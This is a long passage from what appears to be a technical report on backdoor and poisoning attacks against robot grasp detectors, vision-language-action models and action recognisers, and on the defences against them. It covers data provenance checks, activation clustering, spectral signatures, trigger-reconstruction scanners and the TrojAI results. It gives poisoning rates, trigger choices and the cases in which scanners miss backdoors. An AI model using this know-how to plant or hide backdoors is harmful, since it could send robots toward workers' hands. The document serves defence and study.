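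To test the attack in clutter, Li and colleagues piled up soft toys in ten different arrangements and used a detector trained on OCID with 5% of the data poisoned. The arm succeeded in 69.5% of ordinary grasps and 81.5% of grasps on the mark. Clutter may not be the reason the attack was stronger, because the experiments also differed in their training data, objects and share of poison. Li and colleagues attribute part of the attack's success to OCID's varied lighting and backgrounds, which probably helped the planted response carry over to a real camera.

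A smartwatch dial also worked as a trigger, and a supervisor who keeps odd stickers out of a work area would probably not think to ban watches. The detector placed its best grasp on the dial in 81.5% to 95.5% of attempts, depending on what the dial displayed. The researchers kept the watch near the centre of the camera's view and a little away from other objects in these tests.

The attack became much weaker when the mark tilted away from the camera. Moving the mark sideways or turning it flat on the table made little difference. A cuff tilts all the time during a handover, so a mark on it would probably work only some of the time. But in a cell with 400 handovers a shift, if the mark faced the camera properly in one handover out of 20, the robot would still have about 20 chances per shift to follow it.

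In the trials that produced the percentages, the trigger was on a wooden cube, and the person moved the cube into place and withdrew their hand before the gripper closed. Li and colleagues staged the dangerous versions in demonstration videos. In these, a trigger on a person's hand draws the gripper to the hand, or a trigger on a knife makes the robot pick it up and present the blade. The videos show that both outcomes are possible, but no one measured how often they would happen.

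The attack also targets only the grasp-scoring component. In the handover system by Rosenberger and colleagues, the body and hand models would rule out a grasp at a trigger on the back of a hand if they recognised the hand correctly, but they might not rule out a grasp at a trigger on a held object just beyond the fingers. As a defence, Li and colleagues suggest investigating a separate vision module to stop dangerous grasps.

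### Disrupting, redirecting and dropping

An attack on a grasp detector needs only one wrong output per grasp, because the rest of the system moves the arm to whatever point the detector chooses. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces new movements throughout the task, so an attacker who wants a particular result has to control the robot over many steps. Attacks on VLAs differ mainly in how much of the robot's movement they try to control.

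*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack meant only to make the robot's task fail. The attacker is an outside firm that trains the model for a customer, and it changes the training itself, so the share of poisoned data is not a useful measure of the attack. In simulation, the model does its tasks normally until the trigger comes into view, and then its movements become incoherent. One trigger was a red mug, and models without the backdoor still succeeded in at least 93% of attempts with it present, so it was not simply a distraction.

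For comparison, *BadVLA* tested plain data poisoning by mixing in training examples that paired the trigger with random movements. The resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger, so no customer would accept it. This is only somewhat reassuring, because random movements give the network nothing consistent to learn. A poisoned demonstration can instead show a competent robot doing the wrong task, which should be much easier to learn.

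GoBA poisons training demonstrations and is meant to make a robot abandon its instructions and carry out a task chosen by the attacker whenever a particular object is in view. Huang and colleagues tested it in simulation on four vision-language-action models (VLAs), with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attack usually stopped the robot from completing the instructed task but seldom got it to complete the attacker's. With more poisoned data, existing attacks of this kind reached their goal more often, but normal performance frequently suffered. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had adapted GoBA to their own set-up, so their results may understate how well it works.

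Their own attack uses the same 1% and is far more successful. It is meant to make the robot pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate, whatever instruction the robot is given. In the table, the simulated results for GoBA and for Huang and colleagues are averages over the four VLAs and four groups of tasks.

| Attack and platform | Poisoned share | Result with the trigger in view | Normal success without and with the backdoor |
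|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, OpenVLA models in simulation | Attacker runs the training | Task success falls to between 0% and 5% | 95% to 98%; 93% to 100% |
| GoBA as tested by Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | Instructed task fails in 80%; attacker's task succeeds in 13% | 91%; 82% |
| Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | Instructed task fails in 93%; attacker's task succeeds in 78% | 91%; 87% |
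| Huang and colleagues, real arm | About 1% | Instructed task fails in 90%; attacker's task succeeds in 57.5% | 62.5%; 60% |

The same four VLAs without a backdoor failed about 13% of their simulated tasks when the trigger object was present. Their normal success rates in simulation come from published evaluations, which may have used slightly different procedures.

Huang and colleagues trained one policy for a real robot arm on four tasks, with 200 normal and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each. The poisoned policy completed 48 of 80 normal attempts, compared with 50 for a policy trained only on normal demonstrations. That difference is too small to detect in any realistic trial. When the trigger, a blue cup, was in the scene, the robot put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 attempts. In simulation, most of the effect remained after further training on clean data.

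The 1% figure applies to an attacker with more power than a labelling contractor. This attacker has the model's weights, controls the further training and adapts the trigger object to the model. In one of the simulated settings, the full attack completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts. The rate was 68.8% with more conventional training, and 20.4% with an object that had not been adapted to the model. A supplier who can only slip two demonstrations into each batch of 200 should therefore succeed less often, but a customer who hands both the data and the training to the same firm can't count on that lower success rate.

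The low completion rate for GoBA may also understate the danger. Huang and colleagues tracked each step of the triggered attempts on two of the VLAs and found that every attack they compared, even the weaker ones, almost always brought the arm to the trigger object. The weaker attacks failed later, when the robot had to carry the object, release it or leave it standing on the plate. If a person is holding the object, the approach may be the dangerous part, but the researchers would still record such an attempt as a failed attack.

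A backdoor can also cause harm through a single action, without making the robot complete a whole task. DropVLA, another backdoor for VLAs, makes the gripper open. Dropping a foam block would be a nuisance, but a heavy part could fall on somebody's foot. A robot that moves a cup for the attacker in 78% of attempts may be less dangerous than one that occasionally drops a casting above a person's hand.

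### A compromised module between healthy ones

Some robots use several ready-made models instead of a single VLA. A language model breaks the instruction into steps and names the objects, a vision model finds those objects in the image, and a program moves the arm. Wang and colleagues consider a firm that assembles such a system for a customer and adds its own module between the language model and the vision model. This module passes the object names on unchanged until the trigger is in view, and then alters them.

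The original models can all be sound, and nobody has touched their training data. The vision model correctly finds whatever the added module names. In one version, the module changes the order of the names, so a robot told to "put the rubbish in the bin" tries to put the bin in the rubbish. A second version replaces every name with the same one, so the objects stay where they are. The most worrying version substitutes a destination the attacker has chosen, which could be a person.

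Wang and colleagues tested 18 instructions with four vision models on a UR3e, an arm sold for work near people. Without the added module, the robot completed an average of 59% of its tasks. They first used a small model as the module and trained it on 270 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Success on normal tasks fell to 53%, and the attacker's outcome occurred in only 17% of attempts. The module performed poorly on instructions and camera images unlike those in its training data.

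They then replaced it with a large commercial model that had hidden written instructions, so no training data was poisoned. The attack now succeeded in 35% to 56% of attempts, depending on the version, and normal success was 50% to 59%. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 86% to 90% of attempts, and normal success was 83% to 86%, compared with 82% before.

Part of the gap between simulation and reality arose because the robots sometimes failed even at normal tasks. With a vision model that let the arm complete 89% of its normal tasks, the attack that substitutes a destination succeeded in 83% of attempts. With another vision model, the arm completed only 31% of its normal tasks and the same attack never worked. A better vision model may therefore make a robot more useful to both its owner and an attacker.

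When the trigger was a blue block, the added module sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for it and altered the names. A backdoor can therefore activate when no attacker is present, so ordinary trials have some chance of exposing it.

### Models that read people's movements

A robot beside a person may also need to recognise what that person is doing, for example to wait while they are still tightening a screw. One way is to reduce the person to a skeleton, a moving set of joint positions, and have a model classify the movement. Zheng and colleagues planted backdoors in three such models, using three public datasets of human actions but no robot. The trigger was a nod, a sideways bend or crossing the hands in front of the body. When somebody made this movement during another action, the model was supposed to report an action chosen by the attacker, such as drinking water.

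With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.1% to 97.3%, depending on the dataset, model and movement. With 2% poisoned, it was always above 89%. Normal accuracy never fell by more than about 1.4 percentage points, and in many cases it hardly changed. The poisoned examples were computer-altered recordings, so Zheng and colleagues also filmed people making the trigger movements in front of a depth camera. With 2% of the training examples poisoned, a sideways bend triggered the attack in 86% to 95% of these tests and a nod in 50% to 80%. With 1% poisoned, the rate for nods was only 25% to 50%.

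A movement used as a trigger leaves no sticker on the bench for an investigator to find, and a firm can't ban its workers from leaning sideways to fetch a part. The disadvantage for the attacker is that people nod and lean during ordinary work, so this kind of trigger may well appear in a trial, whereas an unusual printed mark almost certainly won't. Testers may still miss it, because if the model reports the wrong action for a second while the worker is out of reach, the robot may do nothing unusual.

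Suppose the arm in the handover cell slows down whenever the model detects someone reaching into the arm's path. If a worker leans sideways while reaching for a dropped washer and the model classifies her action as drinking, the arm continues at full speed. A model that estimates where a person is looking from the angle of their head could have a similar fault. It outputs angles instead of a named action, but numerical outputs did not protect the grasp detectors.

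## Checking where training data comes from and what it contains

An attacker who poisons training data has to leave the poisoned examples in it, where somebody can look for them. The firm first lists its data sources and everyone who could have changed them, then locks the version of every file, records a trusted set in-house, and finally screens the rest. Screening comes last because it is wasted if somebody can swap the files afterwards, and because several of the newer methods for robot data need trusted recordings for comparison.

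### Listing the sources

The list should cover every dataset, every labelling contractor and every pretrained model. For the handover cell it might look like this:

| Source | Who could have altered it | What the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Images taken in-house | Staff, and anyone with access to the storage | The originals, with names and dates |
| Labels from a contractor | The contractor's staff and subcontractors | The images as they were before labelling |
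| Public dataset | Any contributor, and whoever hosts the files | A copy of the version used |
| Volunteers' recordings | Each volunteer | The contributor's name with each recording |
| Pretrained vision encoder | Its developer, and everyone who supplied its data | The file, and the developer's account of the training data |

The list in the last row can be very long. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about one million robot demonstrations from 21 institutions. A firm that builds on a policy trained on this collection relies on everyone who recorded or handled the data at those institutions, and it can't check most of them. Names are still useful for the smaller sources, because if one recording turns out to be bad, the firm can set aside everything else from the same person.

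IC3's *AI Data Security*, which American security agencies and their partners issued in 2025, recommends tracking where data comes from, and the law may also require such records. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), summarizing the guidance, adds that firms should require vendors to verify the integrity of the data they provide. A vendor that has never listed its own data sources can't give much assurance of that integrity.

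### Three recordings among 320

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera measured how little poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. They recorded 400 episodes in which a small, cheap robot arm picks up a Lego brick and places it on a black square, and used 320 of them to train smolVLA, a compact open-source VLA. They then trained three versions, with zero, one and three poisoned episodes added. In each poisoned episode, the instruction contained an invented trigger word and the arm held one fixed position. Each version made 120 attempts on the real arm, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word.

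| Poisoned episodes added | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word made the arm lock into a fixed position. With one, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. Poisoning explains only part of the drop in success. The strange word alone cut the clean version's success rate to 27.8%, so that figure, rather than 50%, is the fair baseline for the poisoned versions.

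Bühler and Schutera also argue that the open robotics community assumes its contributors are honest. The community dataset of LeRobot, the open-source platform they used, held 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes, with no guarantee that contributors meant well. At the same 1% poisoning rate, an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes, and could make them from existing recordings without owning a robot. The number might be much lower. Earlier research on language models found that about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of very different sizes, but nobody knows whether robot policies behave the same way. Bühler and Schutera did not study how contributors behave or how anyone vets their data, so their point about trust is an argument rather than a measured result.

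These particular episodes would be easy to find. Each one repeats a single image throughout, the target position never changes, and the instruction contains a word that no honest operator would use. A short program that lists every distinct instruction and flags recordings in which nothing moves would catch all three signs. Such checks take almost no effort, so it makes sense to run them before more sophisticated ones.

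### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one pixel of one image changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The firm computes a hash of each dataset when it accepts the data, stores it somewhere else, and computes it again before every training run. If the two strings match, the dataset has not changed.

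Checking where training data comes from and what it contains protects against an attack that needs no access to the firm. Some public datasets are lists of web links, so a download fetches whatever the linked sites contain that day. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports the agencies' warning that attackers can take over expired domains on such lists and change the contents, and that some attacks on public datasets cost as little as $60. If whoever compiled the list also published a hash of each image, comparing hashes would reveal the change immediately.

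A digital signature links the hash to a named supplier. The supplier signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The name is only as reliable as the system that links it to the key. Under Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid login token from a trusted provider is sufficient proof of identity. An intruder who takes over a contractor's account could therefore sign as the contractor, although the contractor might notice the intruder's certificate in a public log.

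Hashes and signatures let a firm confirm that it is training on the same files it screened, and give it evidence of who supplied them. They don't show that the data is free of tampering, because a contractor can poison a dataset and then sign it. The signature would be valid, and repairing the data would invalidate it.

Tools for signing models are more developed than tools for signing data. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common way to check that a model is authentic and has not been tampered with, while Google (2025) still described dataset signatures as a future goal. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that public model hubs do not show whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. A firm can already hash its own datasets without these signing tools.

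### A trusted set, and a look at the rest

The trusted set consists of images or demonstrations that the firm's staff record on its own robot and label themselves, and that nobody outside the firm can edit. The firm compares all other data against this set, so it should include the gloves, sleeves and lighting of a real shift. The set doesn't protect a model by outnumbering poisoned examples, as the 320 clean Lego episodes show.

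The simplest way to check the remaining data is to look at a random sample. If $k$ of $N$ examples are poisoned and a reviewer views $n$ of them, the chance of viewing at least one poisoned example is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

| Examples | Poisoned | Viewed | Chance of viewing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 323 | 3 | 32 | 27% |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 41% |
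| 500 | 5 | 225 | 95% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 100 | 4% |

The second row uses the numbers from the Lego experiment. The last row has the same share of poisoned data as the one-image attack on a grasp detector in the dose table above.

It's often better to watch every demonstration. The Lego episodes last 15 seconds each, so watching 323 of them takes about 81 minutes. At the same length, the LeRobot community dataset would take about 95 hours, which is tedious but possible. A million demonstrations would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

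The percentages assume that a reviewer who views a poisoned example recognises it. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned examples they view, the 69% in the first row falls to about 42%. Some poisoned demonstrations look like good data. In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations with poisoned ones. They kept only recordings in which the robot completed the attacker's task, and checked that the actions worked when replayed and that the images and actions lined up. A filter that rejects failed or garbled recordings would probably let all five through, but a person might still see that the robot is not doing what the instruction asks.

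Even an attentive reviewer may miss manipulated data by checking only the video. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack triggered by the state of the robot arm rather than by anything in the camera images. Reviewers should therefore also check the recorded arm positions, especially unusual ones that appear in several recordings from the same contributor.

### Poison with the right label

A reviewer can spot a mislabelled image, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "koala". In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) instead made small changes to the pixels of some koala photographs and kept the correct label, so there was no wrong label to find. None of the photographs contained the trigger, a tennis ball, but a classifier trained on them tended to classify a cat with a tennis ball as a koala.

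The attack used 27 altered photographs, or 0.23% of the training images. When the customer trained all of the network's weights, the most effective version of the attack succeeded in 75.3% of tests, compared with 73.0% for an attack that used openly mislabelled photographs. In a face recognition test with sunglasses as the trigger, 30 altered photographs gave a success rate of 99.1%. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a reviewer who opens one of the animal files sees a correctly labelled koala.

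A hash defeats this attack completely in one situation, when a firm sends its own photographs to a contractor for labelling. The contractor should return labels and has no reason to alter the images. If the firm keeps the originals and trains on those, any changes to the contractor's copies have no effect. This does not work for photographs that come from outside, because the firm has no trusted originals of them.

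The attacker in this experiment also had to know what type of network the customer would train. When Dao and colleagues prepared the images for one type but trained another, the attack succeeded in at most 2.4% of tests. Images prepared for four types at once worked on all four, with success rates between 37% and 94%. Since many firms start from the same few pretrained networks, an attacker may not find the type hard to guess.

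*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) extends the same idea from image classifiers to policies that learn by copying demonstrations. The demonstrator's actions stay unaltered, so a reviewer would see a competent person steering a robot through the correct task.

Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences against their attack, and most failed. Two methods that filter training data found some of the poisoned images, but they often flagged many clean ones too. One of these methods dates from 2018, when researchers began to look for signs of poisoning in a network's activations instead of in the images.

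### Looking for two groups in one class

A poisoned classifier may report "speed limit" both for a real speed limit sign and for a stop sign with a sticker on it, but it gets there by different routes. In the first case it responds to the features of a speed limit sign, and in the second to those of a stop sign plus the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference as follows:

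1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the images by class, and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters, so that images with similar activations end up together.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is needed because the fourth always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with 70 to 30 as the worst case, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the images left out. If it classifies most of the images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably mislabelled stop signs.

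On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. However, Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of the data or of the targeted class, far more than the 1% in recent attacks on robots. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that poisoned and clean activations mix when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

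Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for a direction instead of clusters. They also train a network on the suspect data and handle one class at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of activations for image $x_i$, and let $\hat R$ be the average over the class. Subtract the average from each list, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The outlier score of an image is

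$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The poisoned images share a trigger, so they all differ from the average in roughly the same way, while clean images differ from it in many ways. This shared difference shifts $v$ towards the poisoned images, which gives them high scores. If the defender believes that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the method removes the share $1.5\varepsilon$ of the class with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

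In tests with 5,000 clean photographs per class and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to one class, this method often removed every poisoned image. Some of the triggers were single pixels. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works whenever the squared distance between the average poisoned and the average clean activations is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any one direction. The guarantee requires a larger distance when poison is rarer, about $11\sigma$ with 5% poison and about $24\sigma$ with 1%. The method can succeed with smaller distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

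The defender also has to guess $\varepsilon$, and the method removes a number of images based on that guess even if none are poisoned. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images in each of ten classes, the method discards 3,750 images. At least 3,500 of those are clean if only one class contains 250 poisoned images. Researchers still use the idea, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes nearly the same score.

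### Motions do not come in classes

Clustering and spectral signatures both start by grouping examples with the same label. In a robot demonstration, the label of an image is the motion that follows it, and hardly any two motions are identical. Putting all the examples in one group would probably hide the poisoned ones, because the activations would differ most between reaching, gripping and carrying, and $v$ would pick out that difference instead. Both methods can tolerate some mixture. Spectral signatures still worked well when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, as did clustering when Chen and colleagues merged three digits. But neither team tested anything as mixed as a complete handling task.

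Grouping demonstrations by instruction instead may not expose the poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues took their five poisoned demonstrations from five different tasks, so no group would contain more than one. Its frames might still stand out together, but so might those of any clean demonstration that went a little differently. And an attacker who wants the gripper to open at the wrong moment would be using a motion that also occurs in every clean handover.

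### Scoring demonstrations against trusted ones

More recent methods for robot data do without classes and estimate how each demonstration would affect training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, score every moment of a demonstration by its gradient $g$, which describes how that moment would change the policy's weights. The method looks in the trusted set for moments with a similar instruction, picks the ten whose images look most alike, and combines their gradients $g_j$ with weights $w_j$ that favour the closest matches. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two results,

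$$s = \cos\Big(g,\; \sum_j w_j\, g_j\Big).$$

A score near 1 means the moment trains the policy in the same direction as the trusted recordings, and a negative score means it works against them. A demonstration's score is the average over all its moments. In a separate test on one task, comparing each moment with the whole trusted set instead of with similar moments made the scores noticeably worse.

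On a real robot arm, Xu and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, 20 of them from less skilled operators. When the method compared a skilled operator's demonstration with a less skilled operator's, it scored the skilled one higher 98.4% of the time. A policy trained without the demonstrations the method flagged as unreliable succeeded in 54 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for a policy trained on the full set. In simulation, the researchers corrupted the recorded motions or shifted them in time relative to the images, and the method scored the better demonstration higher 97.4% of the time on one group of tasks. It did so 88.3% of the time for natural differences in skill between people who steered simulated robots.

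All of these were errors, not planted triggers. The method might also find planted triggers, since Huang and colleagues observed that poisoned and normal demonstrations often push the weights in conflicting directions. But the trusted set contains no trigger, so it doesn't show what the robot should do when one is present. Demonstrations with unaltered actions may not conflict with anything. Xu and colleagues also tested the automatic removal with 10% to 40% bad demonstrations, not with 1%.

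Filtering out bad demonstrations could even raise the proportion of poisoned ones. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on image data, networks generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so most of the examples with the lowest error can be poisoned. A filter that discards the demonstrations with the highest error would then keep the poisoned ones. Some clean examples are just as easy to learn, so no fixed error threshold precisely separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

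Other methods directly measure how useful each demonstration is. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each one reduces the model's error on a small set of good demonstrations, and *CUPID* (2025) estimates its effect on the robot's success in recorded rollouts. Tran and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that estimates of this kind do not directly apply to backdoors. A poisoned demonstration may look harmless, or even helpful, if the trigger never appears in the rollouts.

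For the handover cell, it seems sensible to use such scores to decide which recordings people should watch first, so that a false alarm takes up some of their time but doesn't discard good data. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for language-model training data, keeps 97.17% of the examples on average when none are poisoned. A robot filter that did equally well would flag about 14 of 500 honest demonstrations, which one person could watch in a few minutes. Some training methods also limit the effect of a given number of poisoned examples, whether or not anyone finds them.

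The *CUPID* approach may be more useful after an accident. If investigators can reproduce the fault with the suspected trigger in view, they could include those rollouts in the analysis and ask which demonstrations contributed most to the failure. They would need the exact files the firm used for training.

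## Scanning and repairing a trained model

A firm that buys a finished model often receives no training data to screen. But it has the weights, and usually some trusted images or demonstrations of its own. With these it can run a scanner, a program that estimates whether a trained model contains a backdoor, and it can try to repair the model. If the assumptions behind the 2022 theorem hold, no efficient scanner can catch every possible backdoor, but the backdoors that researchers have planted in robots are much cruder than the ones in the proof.

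### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Many scanners are based on Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the fact that poisoning reduces how much of an image you have to change to get the attacker's chosen label. To make a clean classifier label any photograph "hand", you have to change a large part of each photograph, because the features of a hand must outweigh those of a bracket or a bolt. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to "hand", adding the trigger is enough, and triggers are usually small.

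For each class, the scanner searches for the smallest change that forces the classifier to give that answer. A change consists of a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$. Applied to an image $x$, it gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. For each class $t$, the scanner solves

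$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(A(x,m,\Delta)),\, t)\big] + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the classifier $f$ answers $t$ for nearly all of them. The second is the size of the mask, meaning the sum of its values, and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the scanner adjusts the mask and the pattern.

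The scanner then compares the mask sizes $s_t$. Let $\tilde s$ be their median, and let MAD be the median of the distances $|s_t - \tilde s|$. Each class gets an anomaly index,

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

in which the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. An invented classifier for workshop objects might give these results:

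| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median (102) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 95 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bolt | 110 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Spanner | 102 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | 88 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Screwdriver | 105 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Glove | 120 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Hand | 18 | 84 | 7.1 |

The MAD is 8, so the denominator is about 11.9, and the scanner flags "hand". It also returns the mask and the pattern it found. An engineer can paste that pattern into new photographs and check whether the classifier labels them "hand", which is much better evidence than the score alone.

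### Grasps and motions have no classes

The grasp detector in the handover cell scores pixels, so a scanner has no list of possible answers to try. It could instead search for the smallest patch that draws the highest score to itself, but a clean detector would have such a patch too, such as a picture of a short metal bar, which should score highly. The scanner also has no other classes to compare the patch with. The firm could run the same search on several detectors it had trained on trusted data, but if it has enough trusted data for that, it might as well use one of those detectors instead of the purchased one.

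Policies are even harder to scan. *TMT* (2026), a paper on defending VLAs, points out that an active backdoor need not produce the same output at every moment. The motion that carries out the attacker's task depends on where the arm is and what it is holding. A scanner would have to guess an outcome, such as the gripper opening, and look for the smallest change to the scene that causes it. That guess might expose DropVLA. But a robot is supposed to open its gripper when a person takes hold of the part, so the search would also find small changes that should open it. GoBA, which sends the robot after the wrong object, is harder to detect because each motion can look normal on its own. Searching over whole sequences of motions would also require a simulator to predict what the camera records after each one.

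A robot built from separate modules is easier to scan in some respects. The object detector in the handover system by Rosenberger and colleagues has classes, and scanners for object detectors exist. The hand model sorts pixels into "hand" and "not hand", so a scanner could search for the smallest change that makes the model label fingers as "not hand". The outlier rule is useless there, however, because with two classes both mask sizes are equally far from the median, and each gets an index of 0.67 whenever the sizes differ. An engineer would have to judge directly whether the change was suspiciously small.

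The VLA defences that *TMT* compares, including the one by Fu and colleagues, all work while the robot is running, and none examines the model beforehand.

### What the TrojAI tests found

In 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI, a programme to develop scanners and test them on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat much like the one facing the buyer of a robot model, in which an outside developer trains the model and the customer cannot see the data or the training.

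The test teams, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and organised them into rounds. In each round, the competing research teams received some labelled models to use in developing a scanner. They submitted the scanner as a sealed package, and NIST ran it without an internet connection on models the teams had never had access to. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, malware detectors and game-playing policies.

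The main score was the AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect scanner would score 1.

Two kinds of scanner dominated. The first kind analyses the weights without running the model. It computes summary figures, such as the largest weight in each layer or the spread of the values, and a separate classifier learns from the labelled models which figures go with a backdoor. One such scanner got through all the models of most rounds in under an hour. The second kind reconstructs triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, and is usually far slower. On object detectors, existing scanners including Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, because they had to search over combinations of objects, positions and false answers. The time limit was ten minutes. One team cut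 the search to a few hundred seconds by considering only patches with polygonal outlines and dropping unpromising candidates early.

The table shows the AUC of a scanner that applies a simple linear rule to the weights, alongside the best result from any other scanner.

| Round | Model designs | Linear rule on weights | Best other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
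| Image classification, September 2022 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing policies, July 2023 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing policies, randomised scenes, August 2023 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear scanner's performance on object detectors fell from nearly perfect to chance level within six months. The first round used a single dataset, while the second mixed several datasets and more varied designs. The scanner failed even though the team had labelled examples from the new round to learn from, which is arguably worse than failing on unfamiliar models. The best result in the second round, 0.93, came from the team with the polygonal patches.

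The game-playing policies are the closest of these to a robot. In the July round, a simulated agent had to cross a room without walking into lava. One team measured how small changes in the agent's input affected its preference for each action and its estimate of how well it was doing. Lava ahead lowered a clean agent's preference for moving forward but did not have this effect on a backdoored one. A scanner based on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 without adjustment on the next round's randomised scenes.

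That is encouraging, but both rounds involved lava, and in the first round the teams had 238 labelled policies to learn from. A firm that buys one VLA with several billion weights is unlikely to have even a few others that it knows to be clean or backdoored.

VLAs are built on language models, so the TrojAI rounds that tested language models are also relevant. Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in April 2024, but Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because the models accept so many possible inputs and their triggers can be as subtle as a topic of conversation. The perfect scores are weak evidence against this view, because the test set contained only 12 models and the TrojAI models in that round all came from the same public model.

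They concluded that scanners easily overfit to the models of one round. Many worked on new architectures and datasets, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs, which a supplier may not disclose. Adapting a scanner from images to language took a lot of work. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models develop shortcuts that behave like backdoors, as Li and colleagues also found with their grasp detector. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

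A good AUC in a competition also makes a scanner look more useful than it would be to a buyer, because half of the test models had backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and 1 in 100 purchased models has a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. That would be reassuring if the 90% detection rate applied to the model in question, but nobody has established such a figure for a grasp detector or a VLA.

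The TrojAI testers found that scanning is considerably easier when a model is a further-trained version of a known one, because the scanner can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. A firm should therefore ask its supplier which public model it started from, and download that model independently. This comparison does not help find a backdoor that was already in the public model.

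### Repair when the trigger is unknown

A firm could also treat the model as if it had a backdoor and try to remove it blindly. TrojAI scored such repairs with a number called fidelity,

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts the attack from 90% to 9% and normal accuracy from 95% to 90% scores $0.9 \times 0.947 \approx 0.85$. This is a sensible way to rank methods, but a poor way to approve a robot. If a marked cuff faces the camera properly in 20 handovers a shift, a remaining rate of 9% still sends the gripper to the worker's wrist about twice a shift.

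**Fine-tuning** continues training the model on trusted data, changing its weights only to reduce error on that data. Because none of the trusted examples contains the trigger, this training doesn't directly penalise the planted response. The response fades only if it depends on weights that the training happens to change.

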